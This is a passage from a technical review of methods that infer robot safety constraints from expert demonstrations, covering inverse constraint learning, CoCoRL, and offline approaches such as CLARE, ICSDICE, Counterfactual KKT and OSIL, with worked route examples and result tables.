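The distributional method came close to the expert on all three tasks. Behaviour cloning is the most informative comparison, because the other two methods assume an expert who cares only about averages. In a related test, most of the advantage disappeared when Wu and colleagues had the method compare averages instead of distributions. The table doesn't show how often the robots exceeded their limits, so it is better evidence of good imitation than of safety.

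The experts in these tests also maximised CVaR, as the learner assumes. This match matters because different attitudes to risk can explain the same behaviour. Suppose the shortcut is worth 4 with an occasional penalty of 10, and the expert prefers the route worth 3. An expert who cares about the average would do this only if the penalty's probability were above 10%. One who cares about the worst 5% of outcomes would do it at any probability above 0.5%. A learner that is wrong about the expert's attitude can therefore misjudge the penalty's probability by a factor of 20. Wu and colleagues found that the choice of risk measure made little difference as long as it was not too far from the expert's own.

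### Is a stated 95% really 95%?

Suppose a learner starts with a 50% probability that the shortcut is forbidden, then sees three demonstrations that avoid it. If the learner assumes an expert with β = 1, the probability rises to 96%. If the expert is really more careless, with β = 0.3, the correct figure is 80%. If the expert doesn't know the shortcut exists, the demonstrations are no evidence and the correct figure stays at 50%, however many there are. More data would then increase the learner's error, and after 20 such demonstrations it would be almost certain that the shortcut is forbidden.

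In these cases the learner is too cautious, but it can also be too bold if it overestimates how rational the expert is. In the earlier example of 20 identical demonstrations, a learner that assumed β = 3.4 remained unsure whether the spare route was forbidden. If the expert's real β is 1 and that route is dangerous, this learner greatly underestimates the risk.

Research on inferring rewards suggests that such errors are serious. *Human irrationality* (2021) compares learners that know how a simulated person departs from perfect choice with learners that always assume the standard exponential model with β = 10. The wrong assumption harmed reward inference far more than the irrational behaviour did. In one example, the person looks only a few steps ahead and walks to a small reward nearby, and a learner using the standard model concludes that a larger reward farther away can't be worth much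 more. A learner that already knew both rewards might instead conclude that the larger one was forbidden.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, prove that very small errors in the model of the expert can cause very large errors in the inferred reward. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) identifies one exception: if the goal is only to rank policies correctly, the model that picks actions with probability proportional to exp(βQ) tolerates a wrong β, but no other kind of error. This tolerance is little help with a confidence level, because the confidence level depends on how quickly evidence accumulates, which β controls.

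Brown and colleagues' method uses this same model of the expert, with β = 10, to estimate how probable each reward is. Its "worst 5%" is therefore the worst 5% according to those estimated probabilities, and they state that the method does not guarantee safety. The stated level also doesn't account for changes in the environment. *Robust Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Model Misspecification* (2024) shows that a difference between the training and deployment environments can make inferred constraints unreliable and lead to unsafe movements.

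A guarantee can be made without a model of the expert, but it needs examples of unsafe behaviour. In *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction*, Feldman, Vincent and colleagues (2025) have a person watch a robot, possibly in simulation, and stop it when it first does something unsafe. The robot then raises an alarm whenever it comes close enough to a state where it was stopped. If there are 19 such states and the next failure comes from the same source, each of the 20 states is equally likely to be the one farthest from its nearest neighbour, so the alarm distance can be set to catch the new failure at least 95% of the time.

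This guarantee holds for any way of measuring distance. But it limits only missed failures, so a poor measure can still cause constant false alarms and make the robot overly cautious. It also applies only to the policy the person watched, because a changed policy may fail in new ways. With fewer than 19 flagged states, the alarm has to cover every state to reach 95%, and a learner that has seen only safe demonstrations has no flagged states.

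## Can more varied demonstrations show what is unsafe and what was merely not chosen?

A confidence or risk level sets how the learner acts when it is uncertain about undemonstrated routes. Demonstrations from experts who have different goals but follow the same rules can remove some of that uncertainty. If an expert takes one of these routes for a different task, the learner can tell that the route is safe and no longer has to balance caution against boldness there. More runs of the same task don't provide this information, and in the SafeQIL tests extra human runs mostly made the results worse.

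### A second errand

Suppose the expert on the four routes also does a second task, in which the same routes earn different rewards.

| Route | Reward in task 1 | Reward in task 2 | Safe? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | 4 | 6 | No |
| Expert's route | 3 | 3 | Yes |
| Spare route | 2 | 5 | Yes |
| Slow route | 1 | 1 | Yes |

In task 2, the expert takes the spare route, worth 5, instead of the shortcut, worth 6. This shows that the spare route is safe and gives the learner another reason to suspect that the shortcut is not. Four possible rules remained after task 1. Two remain after task 2, and they differ only on whether the slow route is safe.

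The second task also makes the stopping threshold easier to choose. With β = 1 and one demonstration of each task, forbidding the shortcut raises the log-likelihood by 1.12 nats per demonstration. Forbidding the slow route as well adds only 0.06, and the learner can no longer forbid the spare route. Any threshold from 0.06 up to 1.12 therefore gives the right answer, whereas with task 1 alone the threshold had to be at least 0.28.

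### A game between policies and a constraint

Kim and colleagues treat constraint learning as a game between two players. The policy player looks for the highest reward it can earn without incurring more cost than the expert under the current constraint. The constraint player then chooses the cost function c that best separates the learner from the expert. If J(π, c) is the expected total cost of policy π, the constraint player maximises

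J(learner, c) − J(expert, c)

The algorithm adds up this difference over the policies from all earlier rounds, so penalising the shortcut still raises a constraint's score after the robot has stopped taking it. This should reduce the forgetting that Peng and Billard describe.

Kim and colleagues prove that, with enough rounds, at least one of the constraints leads to a policy that earns as much reward as the expert and is almost as safe. The expert doesn't have to be optimal, but the true constraint must be among the candidate constraints.

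This guarantee covers only the demonstrated task. If policy training includes an entropy bonus, the constraint player can still gain by forbidding every state the expert didn't visit.

With K tasks, the learner trains one policy per task, but all of them must obey the same constraint. The constraint player maximises the average difference:

(1/K) × Σ [J(learner on task k, c) − J(expert on task k, c)]

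The constraint player may choose only constraints that every expert obeyed. With no constraint, the learner takes the shortcut in both tasks, so the constraint player penalises the shortcut. In the next round, the learner takes the expert's route in task 1 and the spare route in task 2. It now matches the expert on both tasks, and the game ends with both safe routes still allowed.

Restricting the candidate constraints can sometimes substitute for extra tasks. Kim and colleagues first tested the game on single tasks, in which a four-legged robot had to respect a speed limit or stay on one side of a line. They allowed only constraints with a linear boundary, which can't exclude exactly the states the expert didn't visit. After ten rounds, the error in the learned constraint was 0.006 for speed and 0.000 for position. For comparison, they built a version of Chou and colleagues' method, which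 estimates the constraint only once, and its errors were 0.246 and 0.311. The game's error on speed was 0.249 after its first round, so its advantage on that task came from the repeated rounds.

### Ten goals in a maze

The multi-task test used the same kind of robot in a maze whose walls it could walk through, with a penalty of 1 for every step. There were ten goals, each with two starting points, and the learner received demonstrations for all of them.

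A network trained on one goal predicted false walls that would have blocked more than half of the tasks. Kim and colleagues also trained ten separate networks and combined their outputs, but neither averaging the outputs nor taking the highest worked. This would happen if each network forbade everything its own expert didn't visit. Taking the highest output would keep every false wall. Averaging would give a corridor that leads to only one goal a score of 0.9, because nine of the ten networks would forbid it, and that is close to the 1.0 of a real wall.

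A single network trained on all ten tasks recovered most of the maze. Even after one round, the policies matched the experts' reward and violations across the ten tasks. This is good evidence that pooling the data removes false walls. However, Kim and colleagues evaluated the policies on the training goals, so the test doesn't show how the robot would do on a new goal. The robot also had help from a route planner and controllers that could already make it walk in each direction.

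*Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* applies the same algorithm to a simulated car that must avoid one round obstacle. With about 200 combinations of start and goal, the learned constraint resembled the region from which a crash is unavoidable. It also contained errors, which the paper attributes to gaps in the demonstrations. Adding tasks takes a lot of computation because the learner has to train a policy for each one.

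In *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning*, Yang and Sibai (2025) use a variant of the game to train safety filters, which change a robot's planned action only when that action would be dangerous. They warn that if the learner visits a safe state that the expert avoided for reasons other than safety, the method will treat that state as forbidden.

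### How many tasks are enough?

According to Kim and colleagues, a learner needs as many independent expert policies as there are state-action pairs to identify the constraint everywhere. A ten-by-ten grid with four moves would need 400. Each expert must also be optimal and give up some reward because of the constraint. They consider this too demanding and usually unnecessary, since a robot needs to know the rules only in places it has a reason to go.

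In their other answer, they assume that future tasks come from the same source as the training tasks. With enough training tasks, the learner is then nearly as safe and successful as the expert on average over new tasks. Their proof still requires many tasks. Suppose there are 1,000 candidate constraints, and the learner must estimate the average difference in cost for each to within a tenth of the number of steps in a run, with 95% confidence. The formula then gives about 2,120 tasks. Ten were enough in the maze, so the bound is probably far too pessimistic. But the guarantee covers only average performance, so a robot that does something terrible on one task in a thousand could satisfy it.

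### Mixing safe policies when nobody knows the rewards

The multi-task game requires a known reward for every task. This is unrealistic for recordings of ordinary drivers, who have different destinations and ideas of a comfortable speed. *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (Lindner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) presents CoCoRL, a method that doesn't use the demonstrators' rewards. It assumes that all the demonstrators kept within the same limits on expected cost.

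Suppose the cost budget is 0.10 and two safe policies have average costs of 0.04 and 0.10. A robot that tosses a fair coin before each run, then follows one of the policies to the end, has an average cost of 0.07. For any weight w between 0 and 1, the mixture's cost is

w × J(A, c) + (1 − w) × J(B, c) ≤ w × d + (1 − w) × d = d

The learner doesn't need the costs or the budget d, because the inequality holds for any limits that both policies satisfy. Like any soft constraint, the inequality holds on average over runs and doesn't guarantee that every run is safe.

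CoCoRL describes each demonstrator by the average totals of certain features, such as time spent above a given speed. It allows any policy whose totals are a weighted average of the demonstrators' totals. These allowed totals form a convex hull, the smallest shape without dents that contains all the demonstrators' totals. Each flat side of the hull sets a limit on a weighted sum of the features, so an ordinary constrained learning algorithm can find the best allowed policy for a new reward.

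Lindner and colleagues prove that every policy in the hull is safe if each true cost is a weighted sum of the features. They also prove that no larger set is certain to be safe, because for any policy outside the hull, some set of constraints would forbid it and still explain all the demonstrations. CoCoRL therefore forbids every policy that can't be proved safe from the demonstrations, and it has no setting for trading caution against reward.

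The condition on the features is easy to break. For example, one driver might pass a tree 1 metre to the left and another 1 metre to the right. If sideways position is the only feature, driving straight into the tree has a position of 0, which lies inside the hull because it is the average of −1 and +1. The guarantee doesn't apply because hitting the tree isn't a weighted sum of sideways positions. A feature that records contact with the tree would fix this, but only if the designer thinks to include it.

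The proof also assumes exact feature totals, which a real learner must estimate from repeated runs. Suppose there are ten features, five constraints and 200 demonstrators, and a discount of γ = 0.9 limits the cost to at most 10. The learner then needs about 500 runs from each demonstrator to be 95% sure of exceeding no budget by more than 1.

### Why a shared penalty fails

Lindner and colleagues also prove that ordinary inverse reinforcement learning can't always replace the cost budget with a penalty. With a budget of 0.1, the best policy in task 1 takes the shortcut one time in ten. The robot always takes the shortcut if the penalty is below 1 and never takes it if the penalty is above 1. At exactly 1, the shortcut and the expert's route are equally good, so always taking the shortcut is also optimal.

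Tasks cannot always share a penalty, even when their rewards are known. If another task raised the shortcut's reward from 4 to 6 and left the other rewards unchanged, the shortcut's penalty would have to exceed that of the expert's route by 3 instead of 1, and no single penalty can meet both requirements. Kim and colleagues avoid this problem by letting each task weight the shared constraint differently.

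### CoCoRL on grids and at a junction

Lindner and colleagues tested CoCoRL on ten-by-ten grids with 20 goals and 10 cells that the robot could enter only a limited amount, using 100 random seeds. CoCoRL always returned safe policies, and their reward approached the best safe reward as the number of demonstrations grew. None of the three versions of inverse reinforcement learning was reliably safe, even though one was given the demonstrators' rewards.

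An idealised imitator, which stores every demonstrated policy and picks the best one for the new reward, did exactly as well as CoCoRL on both the original and new goals. This supports Kim and colleagues' objection that CoCoRL can only replay what experts have done and may do very badly on a new task. On the four routes, CoCoRL would allow the expert's route, the spare route and mixtures of the two. If both were closed, the robot would stand still. But CoCoRL did better than the imitator when movement in the grid changed from partly random to fully predictable. CoCoRL stayed safe because its limits apply to where the robot spends its time, while the imitator repeated policies that no longer had the same results.

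The second test used demonstrations from artificial drivers at a simulated four-way junction. CoCoRL needed about 200 demonstrations to earn a high reward. With fewer, the hull was small and the optimiser sometimes found no policy inside it. The car then defaulted to waiting at the junction, which was safe but earned no reward.

Given demonstrations of only left and right turns, CoCoRL could drive straight ahead safely and well. It also stayed safe when Lindner and colleagues replaced defensive traffic with aggressive drivers. The imitator did better than CoCoRL on the original tasks, but it had no policy for driving straight and became unsafe in aggressive traffic. Inverse reinforcement learning usually avoided crashes but violated speed limits and safe distances when they conflicted with the reward. The driving features were coarser than those in the grids, which left CoCoRL room for behaviour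 that no one had demonstrated.

### Telling taste from rules

CoCoRL doesn't rely on rewards, so it misses some evidence. Without information about what a driver wanted, it can't detect that the driver passed up something better. Multi-Objective Constraint Inference, which Shah and colleagues tested on walkers who preferred grass or rocks, estimates those preferences along with the shared constraints. The demonstrations don't need to be labelled by type of expert, but the user must specify how many types there are.

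The algorithm repeats three steps. It first estimates how likely each run is to have come from each type. If a grass-lover would produce a run with probability 0.6 and a rock-lover would produce it with probability 0.1, and the types are equally common, the run came from a grass-lover with probability 0.6/0.7 = 0.86. It then adjusts each type's reward to fit the runs, weighted by these probabilities. Finally, it runs the greedy search for forbidden states, scoring each state by how much forbidding it improves the fit for all types together.

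On a five-by-five grid, the learned constraint had a mean squared error of 0.027, compared with 0.25 for McPherson and colleagues' method and 0.36 for the neural single-score method. If each map only marks cells as allowed or forbidden, these errors correspond to less than one, about six and about nine wrong cells out of 25, respectively.

Telling the experts apart explains little of this improvement. Shah and colleagues repeated the test on 50 sets of demonstrations, modelling the experts first as two types and then as one. The error was 0.023 with two types and 0.027 with one, a small difference given standard deviations above 0.03. The single-type version did as well as the main result, so most of the gain must have another source, perhaps fitting the reward to the demonstrations instead of taking it as given. A grid where the two groups' preferences conflict more might show a larger benefit.

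### Asking for the right demonstration

A learner that can choose the next task can pick a helpful one rather than wait for it. In the four-route example, it could close the expert's route and ask for another run of task 1. If the expert takes the spare route, that route is safe. If the expert takes the slow route, the slow route is safe and the spare route is probably forbidden.

*Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* automates this kind of request for robots that take short, smooth paths around unknown obstacles. The learner uses a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives an estimate and an uncertainty for every point in space. It draws several plausible obstacles from the model and finds the point on each obstacle's surface where the model is least certain. It then chooses a start and a goal so that the best path between them should press against that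 point.

The paper compares these requests with randomly chosen starts and goals. The table shows the share of test points the learner wrongly classified as safe or unsafe.

| Simulated task | Chosen requests | Random requests |
|---|---|---|
| Wheeled robot, obstacle 1 | 0.04% | 2.1% |
| Wheeled robot, obstacle 2 | 0% | 0.9% |
| Wheeled robot, obstacle 3 | 0.4% | 5.1% |
| Quadcopter | 0.8% | 5.8% |

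For the wheeled robot, most of the difference was near the edges of the obstacles, where a robot taking a short path is most likely to go. The chosen requests also did better in tests with a real robot arm, though the paper gives no accuracy figures for those tests.

The method requires a model of how the robot moves and the quantity the expert is trying to minimise. It may also make unsafe requests. In these experiments, the learner could propose a starting point with an estimated chance of being safe of only 30%, and a human expert would have to notice the danger and refuse.

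### Places no one has a reason to go

The demonstrations from both errands still don't show whether the slow route is safe. Only a task in which that route was the best one left would show this, and many real tasks can't easily be rearranged that way.

Generating alternatives to the demonstrations doesn't help with this either. Zhang and colleagues used this approach successfully in four simulated mazes, where the overlap between the learned and true forbidden regions averaged 0.71, compared with 0.43 for an earlier method. But they keep only alternatives that appear to earn more than the expert did, so they would never keep the slow route.

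The gap matters only when a new task makes the slow route attractive to the robot. Whether the robot may take that route then depends on the method's default. CoCoRL would forbid it, while a learner that looks for the smallest constraint would allow it.

Pooling demonstrations also relies on all demonstrators following the same rules. If a maintenance worker with a permit takes the shortcut while its alarm is switched off, a learner that must allow every demonstrated step will treat the shortcut as allowed for everyone.

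## How is the balance set when the learner may not experiment?

During training, SafeQIL and most methods that learn a safety score send the robot into places that may be unsafe. This is harmless in a simulator, but on a real road or in a hospital it may cause the accident the learner was supposed to prevent. In 2020, *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* named offline learning, which uses only recorded data, as a future extension for settings such as industrial plants, where even a simulator is hard to build.

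A learner that can't experiment tends to overrate whatever its data don't cover. Suppose ten unfamiliar routes are each worth 2, and the learner's estimate of each one has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. On average, the highest of the ten estimates will be about 3.5, so the learner prefers that route to the expert's, which is worth 3. A robot that could try the route would soon correct the mistake, but an offline learner can't try it.

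Mistakes in the learner's model of the world also distort what it infers about the expert. If the model wrongly has a dead-end street leading to the goal, the learner may infer that a rule keeps the expert out of that street.

### Two kinds of doubt

An offline learner can be unsure how the world will respond to its actions, or unsure what it is allowed to do. For example, a robot car may not know whether its tyres will grip on an icy bend, or whether it is allowed to enter a private road. A thousand recordings of other cars on the private road would show where it leads, but not whether the robot car may enter, because the drivers may all have been trespassing.

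Caution about one kind of doubt doesn't provide caution about the other, and most offline methods deal with only one of them directly.

### Penalising what the learner can't predict

*When Demonstrations Meet Generative World Models* (Zeng, Li and colleagues, 2024) adapts maximum-likelihood inverse reinforcement learning to recorded data. Its method, Offline ML-IRL, uses a small set of expert demonstrations and a large set of recorded steps from any source, without rewards. It first trains a world model, which predicts the next state from the current state and action. The world model is an ensemble of separately trained neural networks, each of which predicts a next state and a spread around it. The method takes the largest spread as the uncertainty u(s, a).

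The method then solves two problems, one inside the other. For any candidate reward r, the inner problem finds the policy π that maximises, in the world model, the average of

Σ γᵗ [r(sₜ, aₜ) − k u(sₜ, aₜ) + entropy of the action choice]

The outer problem chooses the reward whose cautious policy makes the demonstrations most likely, by maximising the average over demonstrations of

Σ γᵗ ln π(aₜ | sₜ)

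Like other recent methods, the algorithm alternates between small policy and reward updates, but the robot does all its trial and error in runs simulated by the world model.

The weight k sets how strongly the policy avoids unpredictable steps. To see its effect on the four routes, keep the rewards fixed for a moment, with an uncertainty of 0 on the expert's route and 1 on the others:

| Weight k | Shortcut | Expert's route | Spare route | Slow route |
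|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.64 | 0.24 | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| 1 | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| 3 | 0.12 | 0.86 | 0.02 | 0.01 |

A larger penalty weight moves the robot towards the expert's route. But if that route is closed, the robot takes the shortcut 84% of the time at every weight in the table, because the penalty is the same for all three remaining routes. The penalty on the shortcut also disappears if the records include many runs of it by careless drivers. The world model then predicts the shortcut well and the uncertainty falls to 0, although the shortcut is as dangerous as before.

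The penalty therefore covers uncertainty about the world. The method relies on the fitted reward to reflect what is allowed, since fitting lowers the reward on routes the expert doesn't take, but the penalty weakens this effect. With k = 0, the likelihood gradient on the shortcut's reward is −0.64, but with k = 3 it is only −0.12, because the penalty already accounts for most of the expert's avoidance. The learner may then keep a high reward for the shortcut, which becomes a problem if someone later reuses that reward with a better world model.

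Zeng and colleagues took the penalty's settings, including its weight, from earlier work that had tuned them for ordinary offline reinforcement learning. They report no results for other weights, so their experiments don't show how the weight affects the balance.

### What the guarantee covers

The algorithm maximises an approximation to the true likelihood, because the demonstrations come from the real world but the policy is computed in the world model. The error in this approximation is at most a constant times the world model's average error on the steps the expert takes. So if the records cover the expert's steps well enough, the reward function that maximises the approximation also nearly maximises the true likelihood, even if the records don't cover every other possible step.

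Meeting the "well enough" condition can require a great deal of data. Halving the permitted loss in likelihood quadruples the number of recorded steps the proof requires. That number also grows with the fourth power of 1/(1 − γ), which is a factor of 10,000 when γ is 0.9 and 100 million when it is 0.99. This is a worst-case bound, and the method worked in practice with one or two million recorded steps.

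The guarantee is stronger if the reward is a weighted sum of features and the expert is optimal under such a reward. The learned policy is then close to the expert's on average over the states the expert visits. Like the likelihood, this guarantee does not cover states absent from the demonstrations.

The tests used three simulated robots and hid the true reward. This table gives average scores with five expert trajectories and a set of recorded steps that mixed expert and mediocre behaviour:

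| Method | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline ML-IRL | 11,231 | 3,347 | 4,201 |
| Behaviour cloning | 4,472 | 2,801 | 2,329 |
| ValueDICE | 1,125 | 3,073 | 3,191 |
| CLARE | 623 | 3,350 | 959 |
| Expert | 12,175 | 3,512 | 5,384 |

With each of three kinds of recorded data, Offline ML-IRL had the best score on HalfCheetah and Walker, but never on Hopper. With only mediocre recorded data, it scored 2,453 on Hopper, below all three competing methods. It needed few demonstrations, scoring 10,812 on HalfCheetah from a single expert trajectory.

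These scores measure only reward. In Wu and colleagues' later test with rare, severe penalties and risk-averse experts, the same method came last on all three robots. Its uncertainty penalty is based on what the world model can't predict, so it can't replace knowing how much the expert feared a bad outcome.

### Putting the caution into the reward

*CLARE* (Yue, Wang and colleagues, 2023), which nearly matched the expert on Hopper but failed on HalfCheetah in the last table, builds its caution into the learned reward. It too trains an ensemble as a world model and then trains the policy in it. As usual, each reward update lowers the reward of steps simulated by the model and raises the reward of expert steps, but it also gives every recorded step an extra weight that depends on the model's uncertainty at that step.

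The user sets an uncertainty threshold. If an expert step's uncertainty is above it, the extra weight cancels the step's usual increase in reward, so the learner no longer tries to imitate that step. CLARE then divides the lost weight equally among all recorded steps at or below the threshold, whoever took them. A lower threshold makes the learner rely more on well-recorded behaviour.

This protects the robot from an inaccurate world model, but it can make the robot less careful about the rules. Suppose the records contain 100 expert steps and 900 steps by other drivers. Twenty expert steps are above the uncertainty threshold, while 80 expert steps and 420 of the others are below it. The twenty uncertain expert steps lose a combined weight of 0.20, which CLARE shares among the 500 certain steps. The other drivers' steps then make up 420/500 × 0.20 = 0.168, or about 17%, of the behaviour the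 learner imitates. If those drivers often took the shortcut, the robot becomes more willing to take it too.

Yue and colleagues derive these weights from a bound on how much reward the learner can lose compared with the expert. The bound adds the world model's error, multiplied by 2γ/(1 − γ), to the learner's distance from the demonstrations. With γ = 0.99 the multiplier is 198, so even a modest model error can make the ideal weights drop an expert step. The true model error is unknown, so the practical version uses the ensemble's largest spread instead.

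They tested thresholds from 0.1 to 1 on a normalised scale and found that lower thresholds gave higher reward. The best value varied between tasks, so they advise tuning it. But this test used only expert data, so a lower threshold couldn't lead the learner to copy worse demonstrators.

When half the data came from the expert and half from random behaviour, CLARE scored 2,874 on Walker, compared with 257 for IQ-Learn and 18 for behaviour cloning. It probably scored low in the other comparison because the expert supplied only 5,000 demonstrated steps there, against a million or more recorded ones. Zeng and colleagues also give this explanation, noting that CLARE is designed to match all the recorded behaviour and so imitates the mediocre behaviour that makes up most of it.

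### Looking for violations in the records

*Learning Constraints from Offline Demonstrations via Superior Distribution Correction Estimation* (Quan, Xu and Liu, 2024) starts from uncertainty about what is allowed. Its method, ICSDICE, searches a fixed dataset for behaviour that would earn more than the expert's. It applies the familiar inference that a good expert would have behaved that way if the rules had permitted it.

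ICSDICE can't run a new policy to find such behaviour, so it reweights the steps already recorded. Suppose the records contain 60 runs of the expert's route, 20 of the shortcut and 20 of the spare route. If the shortcut gets all the weight, the reweighted data describe a robot that earns 4, compared with the expert's 3. A pattern of visits to states and actions that earns more than the expert's is called a "superior distribution". Liu and colleagues explain that every superior distribution must include at least one forbidden step.

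It may also include permitted steps. A mixture of 60% shortcut and 40% spare route earns 3.2, which is also above 3, but only the shortcut is unsafe. ICSDICE therefore favours sparse constraints, which forbid few steps. Here, forbidding the shortcut alone is enough, because no mixture of the other two routes earns more than 3.

The search also subtracts a penalty for departing from the recorded behaviour. A heavy penalty keeps the search close to well-recorded steps, where the estimates are more reliable, but it may hide a violation that appears in only a few runs.

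The main drawback is that the records must contain violations. Reweighting can't create a run that takes the shortcut if nobody recorded one. Zhang and colleagues object that such data may be difficult or unsafe to collect. Recordings of careless drivers already exist, so this objection matters less for cars than for a new surgical robot. Coverage is also a wider problem for methods that correct recorded distributions. *Revisiting Distribution Correction Estimation for Offline Imitation Learning with Suboptimal Dataset* notes that existing methods either require strict coverage of the relevant behaviour or add a penalty that limits their performance.

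### Imagining violations instead

Zhang and colleagues do not need records of unsafe behaviour because they generate the better-scoring alternatives in a learned world model. Their method, Counterfactual KKT, combines these simulated runs with the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions, which the best permitted choice satisfies in many smooth problems.

Let g be a function that is zero or negative where behaviour is allowed and positive where it is forbidden. The conditions use a multiplier λ, which measures how much reward the expert would gain if the constraint were slightly looser:

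- g ≤ 0, so the expert obeys the constraint.
- λ ≥ 0 and λ × g = 0, so λ can be positive only at the boundary, where g = 0.
- the slope of the reward = λ × the slope of g.

Suppose a driver earns 1 more point for each extra kilometre per hour but stays at 100 km/h. The reward's slope is 1, so λ can't be zero and 100 must be the limit. If the reward instead peaked at 100, its slope there would be zero, and we could conclude only that the limit is at least 100. With many steps, the conditions also include how each action changes later states, so the learner needs a model of the world.

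The conditions can be very informative when the form of the constraint is known. From one expert trajectory per robot, Zhang and colleagues estimated how far backwards two robots could go when the true limit was 3 units. They got 2.98 for HalfCheetah and 2.05 for a four-legged robot. The second estimate is too cautious, and they link the error to demonstrations that satisfied the conditions less well. With the same form of constraint and additional suboptimal data, ICSDICE's estimates were 1.23 (too cautious) and 3.99 (too bold).

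When the form of g is unknown, a neural network represents it. With this network, applying the full conditions to whole trajectories made training unstable, so the method uses an approximate version that treats each step separately. It also trains g on imagined runs, made by randomly changing the expert's actions for 24 steps. If a run appears to outperform the expert, the network learns to give it a positive average g.

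These imagined runs start at a demonstration but may move away from it. On the simulated robots, each action ranges from −1 to 1 and the random changes have a standard deviation of 2, so over 60% of the altered actions hit one of the limits. The world model learned only from the expert, who may seldom take such extreme actions. Nothing in the method penalises uncertain predictions, so an error in the world model can make a harmless action appear to earn a high reward, and the method then treats that action as forbidden. The method accounts for uncertainty about what is allowed but largely assumes that its world model is correct. Zhang and colleagues leave uncertainty about the world to future work.

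### Each half errs in its own direction

Zhang and colleagues trained three versions of the constraint, one with only the imagined runs, one with only the KKT conditions, and one with both. They then measured how many steps each version would allow in a dataset of safe and unsafe behaviour.

| Task | Truly safe | Imagined runs only | KKT only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged robot, speed limit | 77% | 0% | 99% | 68% |
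| Four-legged robot, joint-speed limit | 63% | 0% | 89% | 53% |
| Hopper, joint-angle limit | 45% | 0% | 59% | 24% |
| HalfCheetah, position limit | 51% | 0% | 39% | 36% |
| Two-legged walker, speed limit | 26% | 0% | 69% | 20% |

A learner given only the imagined runs sees only forbidden examples and rejects everything. On HalfCheetah, the resulting robot never broke the rule and earned a reward of −3. The KKT conditions alone usually allow too much, because they apply only to the expert's steps. Using both the imagined runs and the KKT conditions comes closest to the true shares on average, though it still errs towards caution on every task.

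The network can allow roughly the right number of steps and still allow the wrong ones. A more direct measure is the chance that it gives a random unsafe state a higher g than a random safe one, where guessing would give 0.5. The combined method reached 0.99 on HalfCheetah but only about 0.6 on Hopper and on the four-legged robot with the joint-speed limit. The imagined runs alone did slightly better on average, at 0.78 against 0.75. The conditions therefore mainly help by setting the boundary between safe and unsafe.

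### Fewer violations, with some help

In the main comparison, Counterfactual KKT learned the constraint from 50,000 expert steps. ICSDICE and SMODICE, an imitation method adapted to produce a constraint, also received 200,000 suboptimal steps. The table gives the average number of unsafe steps per episode of up to 1,000 steps, over ten training runs.

| Task | ICSDICE | SMODICE | Counterfactual KKT |
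|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged robot, speed limit | 87.5 | 86.8 | 2.8 |
| Four-legged robot, joint-speed limit | 82.3 | 124.2 | 15.3 |
| Hopper, joint-angle limit | 110.6 | 82.9 | 17.6 |
| HalfCheetah, position limit | 83.0 | 313.1 | 54.3 |
| Two-legged walker, speed limit | 170.1 | 37.6 | 74.3 |

Counterfactual KKT had fewer violations than ICSDICE on every task. It earned slightly more reward on two of them and less on the other three. On the first task, for example, it earned about 10% less reward (1,130 against 1,257) but had 97% fewer violations.

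The walker's result is worse than it looks. The robot gets a point for each step it stays upright but earned only 410 in total, so it must usually have fallen early. Unless it was moving backwards, it stayed up for at most about 410 steps and broke the speed limit in at least 18% of them.

To train the final policies, all the methods used the suboptimal data as well as safe demonstrations, after removing the steps their constraint forbade. The experiment shows that safe data can be enough to learn a useful constraint, but someone with only safe data would need another way to turn that constraint into a policy.

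The maze tests come closer to that situation, because a route planner used the learned constraint directly. The robot spent 14% to 21% of its steps in forbidden areas with ICSDICE's constraint, depending on the maze, and 4% to 9% with Counterfactual KKT's. Even with the true map, it spent up to 6% there, because it cut corners. The better overlap with the true forbidden regions in these mazes is weaker evidence about the balance, because every method had to forbid exactly 15% of the map for that measurement. This fixed the amount of caution in advance, so the overlap measures whether a method forbids the right places.

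### Using examples of what to avoid

People can sometimes supply examples of bad behaviour even when they can't write down the rules. *OSIL* (Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran, 2026) gives the example of recordings of drivers running red lights. The method takes a small set of such "non-preferred" runs and a large set of successful runs whose safety varies. Neither set has reward or cost labels.

The learner gives each step a cost between 0 and 1 and adds up the discounted costs of a run. If a non-preferred run costs C₁ and a run from the large set costs C₂, the probability that the first is worse is

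exp(C₁) / [exp(C₁) + exp(C₂)]

With costs of 3 and 1, this probability is 0.88. Training raises it for random pairs. Some pairs will be wrong because the large set also contains dangerous runs, but the non-preferred run should be worse in most pairs. A second training objective gives nearby steps of a run similar internal representations, and removing it made the learned policies less safe.

OSIL then trains a policy by minimising

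−average of ln π(a | s) over the large set + α × expected future cost

The first term is behaviour cloning, so OSIL still maximises the likelihood of recorded actions, including those from dangerous runs. The cost term pushes the policy away from the dangerous actions. During training, the weight α grows by a factor of e (about 2.7) if the policy's expected cost is 1 higher than that of the recorded actions, and shrinks by the same factor if it is 1 lower. The user still chooses the starting value of α. Because the policy is compared with the recorded drivers, OSIL doesn't enforce a fixed limit on violations.

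The examples address uncertainty about what is allowed. The cloning term keeps the robot close to recorded actions, which offers some protection against uncertainty about the world. OSIL does not separately measure how well it can predict the consequences of those actions.

Burnwal and colleagues tested OSIL on three robots with speed limits and three navigation tasks, including PointGoal1 and PointCircle2. They compared it with plain cloning and three methods that also use the non-preferred runs. OSIL was about as safe as a method given the true rewards and costs, and they report that it beat the best competitor by a factor of nearly 2.8. Their cost scale sets zero at the cost of that fully informed method, so a factor on that scale wouldn't be a ratio of actual violations.

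On PointCircle2, OSIL became less safe as the number of bad examples was reduced from 50 to 5, but it stayed ahead of the competing methods. OSIL also needs many successful runs, which the paper describes as its main limitation.
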